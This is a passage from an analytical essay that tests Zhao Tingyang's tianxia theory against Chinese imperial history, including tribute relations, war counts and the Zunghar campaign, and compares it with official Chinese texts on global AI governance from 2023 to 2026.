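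This fits Yan's expectation that bilateral agreement would come first better than it fits the view of scholars who put the UN at the center. In September 2026 Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, although four months earlier he had agreed to talk to China about it. The summit is also weak evidence against an earlier forecast of Yan's. The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong predicts Trump & China-U.S. competition* reports that in November 2024 he expected less communication between the two countries over the next four years, along with a technology race. The race is under way, but the leaders have been talking.

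The summit is weak evidence for Qin's theory. He could also cite it, since it kept the relationship going, but almost any theory allows rivals to talk. The two governments held a dialogue in 2024 and had to launch another in 2026, which suggests that the first did not develop into the steady contact his theory calls for. Ren can fairly point out that the two countries agreed to talk without either asking the other to change its political system.

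Yan's prediction about hedging has not been very accurate so far. According to Thomas in *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)*, Yan conceded at the start of 2024 that many East Asian countries had stopped balancing between the two powers and begun to choose sides. He now expects several large countries to move back toward hedging by 2035, mainly because they no longer trust Washington.

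### What such theories can predict

Yan deserves credit for checking his forecasts, which few theorists of world politics do. In a 2024 review, presented in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*, he went through the 298 predictions in *Inertia of History*. He could judge 296 and counted 243.5 as correct, or 82.3 percent, with half a point for one that was partly right. He had overestimated China's growth, partly out of national pride, and failed to foresee that several neighbors would move closer to the United States. Most of his errors concerned the second half of the decade, particularly 2022 and 2023.

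The score is less informative than it looks because Yan's review gives every prediction the same weight, however easy it was. A forecaster who assumed in 2013 that existing trends would continue would also have been right about many things. If that forecaster had scored 80 percent, Yan's theory would have added very little. Yan acknowledges part of this problem, writing that correct predictions of what everybody already expects have little value. He also advises forecasters to rely on realism, so it is unclear how much of his success is due to the moral part of moral realism.

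Theories of this kind are best at predicting slow changes, such as the growing lead of two large economies over the rest. They are much worse at predicting dates and the decisions of particular leaders, as Yan admits. They are poorly suited to AI because a single technical advance could upset the balance of power within months. If AGI arrives well before 2035, norms that take until 2035 to negotiate may come too late to matter.

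In most of his new forecasts, Yan says only that something "may" happen, so no outcome can refute them. A heading in his essay on counter-globalization puts the strategic balance in America's favor, but in the text below it he writes that Trump's policies on tariffs and on the war in Ukraine will probably shift it toward China. Giving probabilities would help readers test his forecasts. If he gave ten of them a 70 percent chance each, about seven should come true, and readers could check in 2035. He would also need to define a norm, for instance as a written limit that both governments accept and that has made each of them stop something it was doing.

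Evidence could count against these theories. If countries that are free to choose regularly preferred the less trustworthy power's AI because it was cheaper or better, credibility would matter less than Yan thinks. Qin's theory would be weaker if years of friendly contact left two governments as suspicious as before, while another pair with hardly any relationship kept a strict agreement because they could inspect each other. Ren's would be weaker if a limit on dangerous AI lasted but only democracies were willing to keep it.

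## What imperial history shows about inclusion

Zhao supports his proposal by claiming that an order centered on China once included peoples with different languages, customs and gods, and that it grew mostly by attracting them rather than by conquest or forced conversion. If he is right, people have already lived in something close to a world with no outside, and a new one looks less utopian.

Zhao compares this growth to a whirlpool. Rival groups competed for the Central Plain, the farmland around the middle and lower Yellow River, because whoever held it also acquired the Chinese script, the classical books and a sacred claim to rule. The winners adopted these things and brought their own peoples and lands with them. The philosopher Roger Ames found this model new and convincing in the Berlin debate that Zhao and colleagues published. In his exchange with Debray, Zhao dates the open and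 diverse China he admires from about 2070 BCE to 1368 CE.

Evidence on inclusion comes from the Zhou system, which Zhao takes as his starting point, and from the much later tribute system, which he says has nothing to do with tianxia.

### The Zhou order

After overthrowing the Shang around 1046 BCE, the Zhou kings kept a royal domain for themselves and granted most of the other land to lords, a practice historians call enfeoffment. Each lord ruled his state, passed it to his heirs, and owed the king loyalty, tribute and troops in return. In Zhao's account, which Zarrow summarizes, the king had final authority as Son of Heaven, but the states governed themselves, and each was too small to threaten him. Shared rituals and music helped bind them together. A minister who fell from favor in one state could serve in another, and Zhao does not consider this going abroad.

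The Zhou order was less inclusive than it sounds. It began with a conquest, and according to Xunzi, the Zhou founded 71 states and gave 53 of them to members of the royal clan. Zhao points out that the tribes the old texts call barbarians also lived within the "Four Seas" and had regular dealings with the center. Zarrow answers that the line between civilized people and barbarians still made some people outsiders, even if it was porous.

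The kings' effective rule lasted only about 275 years. In 771 BCE one of the king's lords joined forces with a people from outside the Zhou states and killed him. The next king moved the capital east, and his successors never regained control. During the Spring and Autumn period (770–476 BCE), strong states fought each other while still honoring the king in name. In the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), they fought to destroy each other.

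Sun Xiangchen had this history in mind when he called tianxia an unrealized ideal. He argued that clear records begin only in the Spring and Autumn period, so the earlier golden age may be largely a Confucian invention. He also thought each vassal state naturally tended toward independence, and that the Roman Empire lasted longer and governed more effectively.

Zhao accepts that the kings actually ruled for 275 years, but he argues that the political model lasted 800 because the strongest states fought to become the new masters of tianxia and none of them tried to replace it. By his account, even the Qin ruler who founded the empire in 221 BCE first meant to restore tianxia, until his minister Li Si persuaded him that a centralized state, though smaller, would give him more real power and keep the lords from going to war again.

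This story does not help Zhao much. By his count, tianxia spent about two-thirds of its existence in decline and war, and Li Si's argument would tempt any leader strong enough to dominate the rest. Zhao explains that the system declined because the royal house gave its vassals more than it received and ran out of land to distribute, while the vassals enriched themselves. Their loyalty apparently depended on rewards that the royal house could not supply forever.

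In Berlin, Ralph Weber criticized Zhao's use of sources. Zhao relies almost entirely on Chinese scholarship for his history, although Western specialists have studied newly excavated manuscripts, and some of them think early Chinese history needs to be completely rewritten. Where ancient thinkers disagree, Zhao tends to treat them as completing one another, so that Laozi supplies what Confucius lacked. Weber thought Zhao had smoothed over the differences to arrive at a single all-inclusive tradition, and that the history in the book was, oddly, "a-historical".

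Zhao answered that manuscripts buried for 2,000 years could not influence anybody, whereas the books people kept copying formed the Chinese mind. He had left out most Western studies of China because he wanted to work from the original concepts. As he did with Sun, he separated his theory from its Zhou inspiration and left the facts to historians. His point about manuscripts is a good one for the history of an idea. It is much weaker as a guide to how the Zhou governed, because later editors could alter the books they copied but not the buried texts.

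### Missions, titles and trade

Historians know far more about the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912). The American historian John King Fairbank, writing from the 1940s on, made "tribute system" the standard name for their foreign relations. *Hegemon and Instability* (2022), a study of precolonial Southeast Asia, outlines the bargain he described. Foreign rulers acknowledged China's supremacy by paying tribute and received official recognition and profitable trade in return.

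Recognition took the form of investiture, in which the emperor confirmed a foreign king's title. Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* begins with Nguyen Phuc Anh, who founded a new Vietnamese dynasty in 1802 and asked the Qing court to recognize him. He wanted to call his country Nam Viet. The court objected because an ancient kingdom of that name had included part of southern China, and it reversed the words to make "Viet Nam". The king needed the emperor's approval even though he had already won his throne without the emperor's help.

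A tributary also sent regular missions. In *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) count 74 Vietnamese missions to the Ming court, or one every 3.7 years, and 42 to the Qing court between 1644 and 1839, or one every 4.6 years. A mission could include hundreds of people, among them scholars, interpreters and physicians. They traveled for months before usually spending about half a year in Beijing, where they traded, held meetings and gathered news. Higher-ranked countries could send missions more often and had better trading privileges.

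Trade gave rulers a reason to accept a low rank. The Ming allowed foreign trade only through tribute missions. The Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu needed money for his struggles at home, so he sent an embassy in 1401 and signed himself as a "subject". According to *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (Hui, 2017), generations of Japanese elites denounced him for it.

In 1382 a Japanese prince had taken the opposite position, writing to the Ming court that the world "does not belong to a single ruler". He was adapting a maxim from the book of Lü Buwei, the Qin minister whom Zhao often quotes. The inclusive reading of tianxia is therefore very old, and the prince used it to reject the order a Chinese emperor was offering him.

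Zhao says that Fairbank mistook tianxia for an imperial tribute system because Western scholars know the Ming and Qing much better than early China. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Explaining the Tribute System* (2013) that the system depended mainly on power, and that the region was not always hierarchical. The Song dynasty (960–1279) and the Liao, a northern empire about as strong, treated each other as formal equals. When another northern people, the Jin, proved stronger, the Song became their vassal. The rules of rank applied even when a Chinese dynasty was the weaker party, which is hard to explain if the hierarchy rested on admiration for Chinese civilization.

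### Korea, Vietnam and the Zunghars

Korea is the best case for the tribute system. In 1388 the Ming demanded territory in northern Korea, and the Korean court sent an army. Its commander, Yi Songgye, decided that fighting the Ming was futile, turned his troops around and seized power. As king, he paid tribute to the Ming and kept the disputed land without a war. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming helped drive the invaders out and did not annex the country. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea in 1627 and 1637 and forced it to submit. No Chinese army attacked Korea again for more than two centuries.

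Earlier dynasties had treated Korea differently. The Han conquered part of the peninsula in 109–108 BCE. The Sui attacked the northern kingdom of Koguryo repeatedly between 598 and 614. These wars strained China so badly that rebellions broke out and the dynasty fell. The Tang destroyed Koguryo in 668 but could not hold the peninsula.

China had ruled Vietnam for much of the first millennium. The first Ming emperor put it on a list of fifteen states that his descendants were not to invade. In 1400 a usurper overthrew the Vietnamese dynasty that the Ming had recognized. A member of the fallen family asked the Ming for help, and they sent envoys with an escort to restore the dynasty. Vietnamese troops ambushed the party just over the border. The Yongle emperor then sent an army of 215,000, and in 1407 he made the country a Chinese province.

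Le Loi, who led the resistance, was badly defeated in 1422 but beat a Ming army of 100,000 in 1427, and the Ming withdrew. He immediately offered tribute, and in 1431 the Ming recognized him as king. Vietnam had won its independence on the battlefield, but both sides described the result as a Chinese emperor's favor to a vassal. This fiction let the Ming retreat without admitting defeat and gave Le Loi security on his northern border.

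The Zunghars were a western Mongol, Buddhist people whose state in what is now northern Xinjiang had fought the Qing on and off since 1690. In 1755 the Qianlong emperor took advantage of a succession struggle to occupy their land. When a Zunghar leader who had helped him rebelled, the emperor ordered his generals to wipe out the Zunghars. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that Qing troops killed about 30 percent of them and smallpox killed 40 percent, while 20 percent fled to the Russians or the Kazakhs. The Qing then settled other peoples on the empty land.

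Zarrow asks whether the Zunghars ever accepted the Qing as a bearer of tianxia, and which distinctions disappeared once the empire took their territory. The Qing clearly violated Zhao's principle of "no outside", but the case also shows that the phrase can be dangerous, because a ruler who believes that nothing lies outside his order can easily see a people that refuses to join it as rebels. Zhao rules this out by making membership voluntary, which it was not for the Zunghars.

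Imperial China also assimilated some peoples by force. Hui contrasts Vietnam with Yunnan, a mountainous region on Vietnam's border. The Mongols conquered an independent kingdom there in 1253. The Ming took over the region, sent in millions of settlers, and gradually replaced hereditary local chiefs with appointed officials. By the early Qing it was securely Chinese. Chinese culture came to Yunnan with soldiers and tax collectors, though some peoples certainly joined China because they found its culture attractive.

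### Counting wars and measuring power

David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, is the leading defender of the view that this hierarchy kept the peace. He told Rorotoko that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan had generally stable borders and very little war with each other, but endemic conflict with the nomadic peoples on their frontiers.

His main method is to count wars. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, collected more than 1,100 entries on violence, mainly from Chinese and Korean sources, and attributed the peace to a hierarchy that all the participants accepted. The later Vietnam study adds the official Vietnamese annals, which scholars compiled under the Nguyen dynasty in the nineteenth century. It sorts 279 incidents between 1365 and 1789, of which the main kinds are these:

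| Kind of conflict | Incidents | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 56 |
| Struggle over who should rule | 89 | 64 |

Interstate war thus occurred in 9.2 percent of the years, though the article's introduction gives a lower figure of 27 years, or 7 percent. Most of the war entries come from the two decades of Ming occupation. Kang and colleagues reason that if power alone had governed the relationship, China would have kept trying to conquer Vietnam, or Vietnam would have armed against China and looked for allies. They found little of either. The Vietnamese court worried mainly about rebels and about its southern and western neighbors.

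These numbers cannot show that hierarchy caused the peace. China and Vietnam were in a hierarchy for the whole period, so there is no period without hierarchy for comparison. Kang and colleagues set the question aside for this reason, but elsewhere in the article they still credit the tribute system with a pacifying effect.

The number of wars also depends on which states are included. In a 2010 book, Kang lists six major wars in East Asia between 1368 and 1841 but counts only two as wars between "Sinicized" states, meaning states with Chinese-style institutions: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and the Japanese invasion of Korea. He excludes the Manchu attacks on Korea because he treats the Manchus as nomads. Hui notes that his list treats them as "Chinese" once they rule China and conquer Xinjiang. She would add the Qing expedition of 1788, which tried to rescue a Vietnamese dynasty from rebels.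 That makes three wars in 474 years, which is still very few. Records of undisputed wars can also differ greatly. Chinese records put the 1788 Qing force at 8,000 men, and Vietnamese records put it at 200,000.

In a 2011 book that Hui draws on, Wang measures Chinese power by troop and horse numbers, grain production, the government's budget and deficits, and rebellions at home, to compare it with what China did abroad. Kang had argued that the Ming could have taken Korea after the Japanese withdrew in 1598 but chose not to. Wang finds that Ming power had been falling since a disastrous defeat by the Mongols in 1449 and was at its lowest between 1549 and 1644. The war in Korea alone cost more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of the government's income.

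Vietnam fits his account too. Kang had said that if China had wanted Vietnam but been too weak to take it, court records should contain debates about how futile an invasion would be. Hui replies that the records do contain such debates. The emperor who gave up Vietnam in the 1420s cited precedents from the Han dynasty, which had also found Vietnam a burden. In her view, each dynasty learned restraint by losing, and tribute then gave both sides a dignified way to stop fighting.

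Hui's explanation seems the most convincing for Vietnam. After 1427 China did not invade Vietnam for 361 years, although in 1540 it massed 100,000 men on the border until a Vietnamese ruler crossed bareheaded to submit. Power explains less about Korea under the Qing. The Qing were strong enough to destroy the Zunghars and could have made serious trouble for Korea, but Korea already gave them the deference and quiet border they wanted. Kang is probably right that an accepted hierarchy can remove a reason for war, at least when the weaker side is willing to defer.

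Even so, Kang's findings raise a problem for Zhao. If a shared Confucian outlook kept the peace, the peace depended on similar cultures, which is the weakness Zhao finds in Kant's plan. Membership did not protect every state, either. The kingdom of Champa, in what is now central Vietnam, appealed to China for help against the Vietnamese, who continued to take its territory. Hui adds that the Chinese-style bureaucracy that helped Vietnam resist China also helped it absorb Champa.

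### The 221 BCE defense

Zhao replies that the tianxia system ended in 221 BCE, more than 1,500 years before the Ming, so nothing the later empires did can count against it. This reply is consistent with his theory, which drops the old hierarchy.

But if the defense rules out the Zunghars as evidence against tianxia, it also rules out Korea's long peace and the 116 Vietnamese missions as evidence for it. That leaves the early Zhou order, which began with a conquest, lasted about 275 years and left few clear records.

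Zhao also does not keep to the date, since the open China he described to Debray continues until 1368. That year is a poor cutoff for an account of peaceful inclusion. The period before it includes the Han conquests in Korea and Vietnam, the Sui and Tang wars against Koguryo, and the Mongol invasions of Vietnam and Japan. It leaves out the best-documented peace with Korea, which began under the Ming, just after the period ends.

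Zarrow thinks Zhao "wants to have it both ways", because Zhao says the tianxia system ended with the Qin but explains much of later China by the survival of the concept. Zarrow also points out an error that makes the empires look more inclusive than they were. Zhao writes that only the Song and Yuan dynasties restricted marriage between peoples, but Qing prohibitions lasted into the twentieth century.

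Zhao could consistently hold either of two positions. One is that tianxia is a modern theory with an ancient name, in which case he can't use the history as support. The other is that the concept shaped later China, in which case he has to accept the Qing destruction of the Zunghars as part of its record, along with the cosmopolitan cities of the Tang. The first position suits him better, since he already calls the theory his own invention, but it leaves him without a historical precedent.

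### Iron and AI

Some writers compare the present to the collapse of the Zhou order. In *Welcome To The New Warring States*, the Shanghai writer Hui Huang likens the United Nations to the late Zhou kings, who commanded deference but had no army. He thinks the major powers are leaving a Spring and Autumn world of shared rules for a Warring States world of open rivalry, in which AI plays the role iron once did. The United States and China each accuse the other of being Qin, the ruthless state that conquered the rest, and he suspects both are right. Gardels, in *Creative Disruption In The Order Of The World*, endorses the comparison and adds synthetic biology as a source of disruption.

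The parallel is good on one point. Qin's rivals knew it was the greatest threat and formed an alliance against it, but the shared danger did not produce lasting cooperation. Qin exploited their quarrels and conquered them one by one. This should worry anyone who expects fear of superintelligence to unite governments.

The analogy is weaker on technology. Iron reached all the warring states, and by Huang's own account Qin won largely through better laws and administration. Iron weapons also could not act on their own and endanger the state that made them, as AI might. Huang imagines a victory unlike Qin's, in which the leading country builds its AI into other countries' vital systems and their sovereignty becomes symbolic. He concedes that the parallels are imperfect. For example, scholars in the Warring States period could move freely between rival courts, while visa rules and secrecy now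 confine many researchers.

Besides warning about rivalry in general, the older cases show that very unequal states can coexist for centuries if the strong one gains little from conquest and the weak one can accept a lower rank without losing control of its own affairs. This might be relevant to how the AI powers treat countries that will never build frontier models.

The tribute system is less relevant to a race between near equals, in which neither side will accept second place. A USC US-China Institute review of Kang's book points out that the system had no way except war to recognize a change in countries' relative power. An AI agreement that fixed each country's share of computing power would need a peaceful procedure for revising the shares.

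If Hui is right, dynasties learned restraint from failed invasions, then forgot the lesson after a few centuries and repeated the mistake. States cannot learn to avoid an irreversible AI catastrophe by first suffering one. The tributary missions also provide no precedent for the verification that an AI agreement would need, because a tributary's ordinary duties did not include opening its arsenals to inspectors.

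The closest precedent for an agreement between two evenly matched powers may be the treaty of 1005 between the Song and the Liao. The Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year, and the two emperors addressed each other as brothers, an arrangement that fit neither tianxia nor the tribute system. The peace lasted for more than a century, until the Jin rose in the north and the Song joined them in attacking the Liao, hoping to recover lost territory. By 1127 the Jin had destroyed the Liao and captured the Song capital. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face a similar test if a third country, or a company, caught up with them.

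## What official Chinese texts on AI take from tianxia

The Chinese government quotes some of the same ancient books as Zhao, but it does so to support an order of equal, sovereign states. Its documents on AI contain little classical language. Its general foreign policy statements contain more, including the saying of Confucius from which Zhao took his idea of Confucian improvement. Even there, sovereignty is the first rule of world order and the United Nations is its center.

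### From a harmonious world to a shared future

President Hu Jintao told a UN summit in September 2005 that countries should build a "harmonious world", in which each would keep the right to choose its own social system. *China's Peaceful Development Road* (2005), published that December by the State Council Information Office, devoted the last of its five chapters to the phrase. Zhao published *The Tianxia System* the same year, and at the time he used "harmony" to describe the relation between peoples in a tianxia order. But Hu had been promoting a "harmonious society" at home since 2004, which explains the slogan well enough without Zhao's book.

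Xi Jinping's own slogan is the "community with a shared future". According to a 2023 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *A Global Community of Shared Future*, he first raised the idea in a speech in Moscow in 2013. At the UN in 2015 he added five points, on partnership, security, development, exchanges between civilizations and the environment, and in Geneva in 2017 he added five goals for the world. Official translators now translate the slogan's Chinese word *mingyun* as "future", but it means "fate". The slogan describes countries whose fates are tied together, and the white paper compares them to passengers on one ship.

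In December 2015, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, Xi extended the slogan to cyberspace. He quoted Mozi, a philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who taught that tianxia is orderly when people care for one another and chaotic when they hate one another. Tianxia here simply means "the world". Xi's first principle for the internet was respect for "cyber sovereignty", each state's right to regulate the network within its own borders. China's State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) still lists it first of four principles, ahead of peace and security, openness and good order. This principle conflicts with Zhao's theory, in which the internet is among the problems to be handled at the world level.

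The 2023 white paper has a chapter on the slogan's roots in traditional Chinese culture, the outlook of the Communist Party, the diplomacy of the People's Republic and the ideas of other civilizations. The chapter includes Confucius's saying that whoever wants to establish himself must help others to establish themselves, and the traditional form of the Golden Rule, which Zhao has rewritten. In the English version of the chapter, the words "Under Heaven" appear only in a motto from ancient India.

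In its white paper on the community of shared future, China's State Council Information Office lists the principle of sovereignty among the community's "essential foundations" and traces it to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Tianxia theorists, by contrast, usually present their order as an alternative to the Westphalian one.

The official texts also use imperial history as evidence of China's peaceful character, as Zhao does, but they go further. They claim that China has no record of colonization or aggression, despite long being among the strongest countries. The Ming conquest of Vietnam and the Qing destruction of the Zunghars contradict this.

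### Five texts that deal with AI

Xi announced China's first general proposal on governing AI in October 2023, at a forum for countries in its overseas infrastructure program. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the proposal as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which aims for AI to help build "a community with a shared future for mankind". A ministry spokesperson quoted in China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* called the proposal part of China's effort to advance that vision. China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within days, with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

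The initiative applies sovereignty mainly to trade in AI. A country that supplies AI products should obey the laws of the country that buys them, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. A foreign chatbot sold in China would therefore have to follow Chinese rules on political speech. The ministry also supports UN talks on creating an international institution to govern AI, which is the closest any of the AI texts comes to Zhao's upper level. But the ministry wants decisions by consensus, with "full respect" for differences between national policies.

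China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published nearly two years later at a conference in Shanghai, is a longer list of measures. Most of its thirteen points concern practical matters such as data centers, shared data sets, energy use and technical standards. It contains neither the slogan about a shared future nor any classical saying. Respect for national sovereignty appears twice, in the plan's general principles and in a passage that makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance. China also endorsed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

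In September 2025 Xi launched a broader proposal for reforming world institutions. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats the slogan and lists AI as one of several fields that urgently need rules. The ministry calls sovereign equality the "foremost premise" of global governance and defines it as every country's right to dignity, freedom from outside interference, its own social system, and an equal part in global decisions.

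The June 2026 white paper on the same initiative contains the clearest trace of tianxia. It attributes China's approach partly to the ancient ideal of "great harmony under Heaven". This ideal comes from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic that describes an age when all under heaven belonged to everyone and people cared for more than their own families. The white paper lists it with other old phrases, such as "the people are the foundation of the state", which is close to Zhao's *minxin*. According to the paper, this inherited wisdom has undergone a "creative transformation", so the paper does not claim to be restoring an ancient system.

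A month later Xi gave a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He did not mention tianxia or the community with a shared future, or use the word "sovereignty". His one ancient quotation, about wise people who adapt to changing times, comes from the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, the record of a debate on economic policy at the Han court in 81 BCE.

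The Chinese version of the speech has two further echoes that English readers would miss. In the English version, Xi promises to protect "homes around the world" with a weather-warning system, while in Chinese he spoke of calm over the "four seas", an old expression for the whole world. He also drew on a famous maxim by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who wrote in 1990 that if peoples appreciate their own beauty, appreciate that of others and share them all, tianxia will enjoy great harmony. Xi used the first and third of its four parts but not the last, which contains the word tianxia.

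| Text | Characteristic phrase | Tianxia or another old source | Sovereignty | Who should govern AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI initiative, October 2023 | "community with a shared future for mankind" | Neither | AI suppliers must respect it | Possibly a new institution, after talks within the UN |
| AI action plan, July 2025 | "global solidarity" | Neither | A general principle | The UN as "main channel" |
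| Concept paper, September 2025 | "sovereign equality" | Neither | The "foremost premise" | Existing institutions, with the UN at the core |
| White paper, June 2026 | "great harmony under Heaven" | Tianxia, as cultural heritage | The "supreme norm" between states | The UN in a "central role" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "a symphony of international cooperation" | A Han dynasty text, but not tianxia | Absent | A broad framework, with an "important role" for the UN |

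The ancient phrases thus appear mostly in the general white papers, while the texts written specifically about AI read much like other governments' policy documents. Xi's speech leaves out sovereignty, but this is unlikely to mean a change of policy, since his government had called it the supreme norm only a month before. The speech's wording on the UN may matter more, though one phrase in one speech is not much evidence. "Important role" is weaker than "central role" or "main channel", and Xi was also welcoming a new AI organization based in Shanghai.

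### Equal states or a level above them

Zhao and the Chinese government both fear global chaos but attribute it to opposite causes. Zhao thinks the world is in chaos because nothing stands above sovereign states. In the June white paper, China's State Council Information Office warns that abandoning sovereign equality would leave the world in "perpetual chaos", because relations between countries would become a game among the great powers.

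Zhao and the Chinese government differ less on domestic questions. Zhao would let states run their own affairs, and the government accepts that treaties and the UN Charter bind everyone. They disagree about cross-border problems when a state disagrees with the rest. Under the consensus rule in the 2023 initiative, a state that disliked a proposed limit on AI could withhold its agreement, but Zhao's upper level could outvote that state and would expect it to obey.

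The official texts also differ from Zhao in calling for greater "democracy in international relations", which in practice means an equal say for states. Zhao's smart democracy gives votes to individuals instead. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, would have the same say as China under the official version, but under Zhao's, China would have more than 100,000 votes for each of Nauru's. Many small countries would have good reason to prefer the official version, which may be part of its appeal.

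One passage in the June white paper sounds like Zhao. It calls for countries to be "united under a single system, order, and set of rules". But the paper says this requires a stronger UN, which Zhao thinks cannot achieve it, and that the present system needs reform rather than complete replacement. Because China has a veto in the Security Council, it can support the UN's authority over most countries without placing itself under that authority.

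Nothing in the official texts presents sovereign equality as a temporary stage. In the 2025 concept paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises to defend the UN-centered system however the international landscape changes. The texts therefore don't support the argument that China would protect sovereignty now and outgrow it later, with tianxia as a goal for the distant future. Someone defending a link between the texts and tianxia could make that argument, since Zhao himself says that conditions for tianxia are not yet ripe.

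### Zhao on diplomacy and community

Zhao distances himself from official policy, insisting that tianxia is not diplomacy and belongs to the future. If so, no current Chinese policy can be an instance of it. He called China an example of sorts in his conversation with Hanafi, but he meant its internal variety, not its conduct abroad.

Zhao objects that the word "community" implies shared beliefs, but this objection fits the English slogan better than the Chinese one. People can share a fate without sharing a belief, as passengers on a ship do, and Zhao has compared his own order to Noah's Ark. He and the government are closer on this point than their wording suggests. The government says in its 2023 white paper that it wants countries with different ideologies and social systems to work together, and denies that it aims to replace one system with another.

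But the government does ask for some shared beliefs, promoting six "common values of humanity": peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Governments that agree on these words can still disagree about what they require, as China and the United States do about democracy. Zhao meant compossibility to make such a list unnecessary.

In Shanghai, Xi said that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI, whereas Zhao wants to keep human values out of machines. Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", as Zhao does, and answered that AI should remain a trusted tool under human control. He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not mention Zhao's remedies, which are a built-in self-destruct device and a political authority above states.

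### Borrowed words and common ancestors

Some scholars connect tianxia directly to the official slogan. Kallio's *Xi Jinping thought and China's future foreign policy*, a 2018 briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues that Xi built his community on the ancient ideal of "great unity under Heaven". The June 2026 white paper supports this reading because it cites the same ideal, in slightly different English, as part of Chinese heritage. Kallio also found that the community then had no concrete global form, though he thought China was building a regional one in Central and Southeast Asia.

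FIIA's paper also discusses the Chinese legal theorist Qiang Shigong, who uses tianxia to explain the national revival that Xi promises. Qiang starts from the Confucian principle that families are the roots of the state and states are the roots of all under heaven. His use of tianxia differs from Zhao's because he makes the state a foundation of the world order, while Zhao thinks political thought should start with the world.

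The official texts share ideas as well as words with Zhao. The 2023 white paper tells countries to stop maximizing their own interests and to consider those of others, which resembles relational rationality. It also rejects the "winner-takes-all" outlook, and the 2026 white paper says every country should become a winner, which is almost the test of Confucian improvement. The 2025 concept paper opposes all "exclusionary arrangements", which recalls the principle of no outside.

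Such resemblances are weak evidence because they are easy to find. In *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, an essay for the SOAS China Institute, Tang Meng Kit (2025) writes that Xi's speeches often echo the moral vocabulary of tianxia, and gives "civilisational dialogue" and "mutual learning" as examples. He adds that some people call China's proposals on cyberspace and AI "digital Tianxia". But Powell (2026), in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, takes mutual learning between civilizations as a sign of Daoist harmony. The same phrase cannot be good evidence for both readings. The language of civilisational dialogue is also not uniquely Chinese, since the UN made 2001 its Year of Dialogue among Civilizations at Iran's suggestion.

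Powell, a columnist who strongly favors China's approach, finds ancient philosophy throughout Xi's speech but never mentions tianxia. He calls the order he sees in it "Digital Westphalia", in which states control their own data and technology while their systems still work together. This idea fits the official defense of sovereignty much better than "digital Tianxia" does.

Chinese academics who explain the policy to the public also do so without using tianxia. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), by the vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, describes a balance between innovation, security and development, and mentions no ancient source. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), published in the *People's Daily* that August, takes its main idea from economics. Chen works at a center for the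 study of Xi's thought in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which also employs Zhao. If officials wanted tianxia to be their doctrine on AI, writers like these would probably use the word.

Zhao and the official texts both quote Confucius on helping others to establish themselves, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because every educated Chinese reader knows the line and each could have taken it straight from the *Analects*. Ideas that Zhao invented would be stronger evidence, but his revised Golden Rule, his idea of compossibility, his "internalization of the world" and his voting scheme do not appear in any of the five texts that deal with AI. Where the 2023 white paper overlaps with his work on the Golden Rule, it uses the version he rejects.

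The most likely explanation is therefore that Zhao and the government's drafters both drew on Confucian writings about order and mutual benefit, but used them to reach different conclusions about the state. Zhao could also have influenced the drafters directly, since his books were available before most of these documents, but the order of publication doesn't prove that officials read him.

A search for the word tianxia can miss both the word and the idea. Translators often turn tianxia into "the world", so it may not be visible in an English text, just as the English version of Xi's speech obscures the reference to the four seas. The Chinese text of that speech does not contain tianxia. An official can also hold the idea without using the word, perhaps because it would alarm neighboring countries.

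The texts alone don't show whether anything like that happened. Xi's speechwriters may have cut Fei's maxim to avoid the word tianxia, or because two phrases sounded better than four. A government might defend sovereign equality because it believes in it, because it wants to keep controlling its own internet, or because small countries like to hear it. The sentence in the white paper would be the same in each case. Early drafts or officials' recollections could show whether anyone consulted Zhao's work. China's actions when sovereign equality conflicts with its interests are a better guide to its motives.

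## The charge that tianxia is Chinese hegemony

Many readers outside China suspect that a world with no outsiders would in practice be run from Beijing. Zhao denies this, and at least one Chinese scholar who is otherwise critical of his theory agrees with him. The critics' complaints also differ, so a reply that satisfies one critic may not satisfy the others. William Callahan objects to how the theory treats people who are different, June Teufel Dreyer to its inequality, Ge Zhaoguang to its bad history, and Zhang Feng to its lack of a plan.

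### Four complaints

Callahan, a scholar of international relations, wrote the best-known version of the charge. In *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), he concluded that tianxia would bring "a new hegemony" rather than end the dominance of one power over the rest. In his view, it would revive imperial China's hierarchical government, updated for the twenty-first century. He objected that Zhao's approach encourages converting people with other ways of life, though he did not accuse Zhao of planning to conquer them.

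Callahan also expected tianxia to have more effect on politics inside China than on the world, because it blurs the line between nationalism and cosmopolitanism. Someone who believes that their country's tradition is the universal one can be both a patriot and a citizen of the world.

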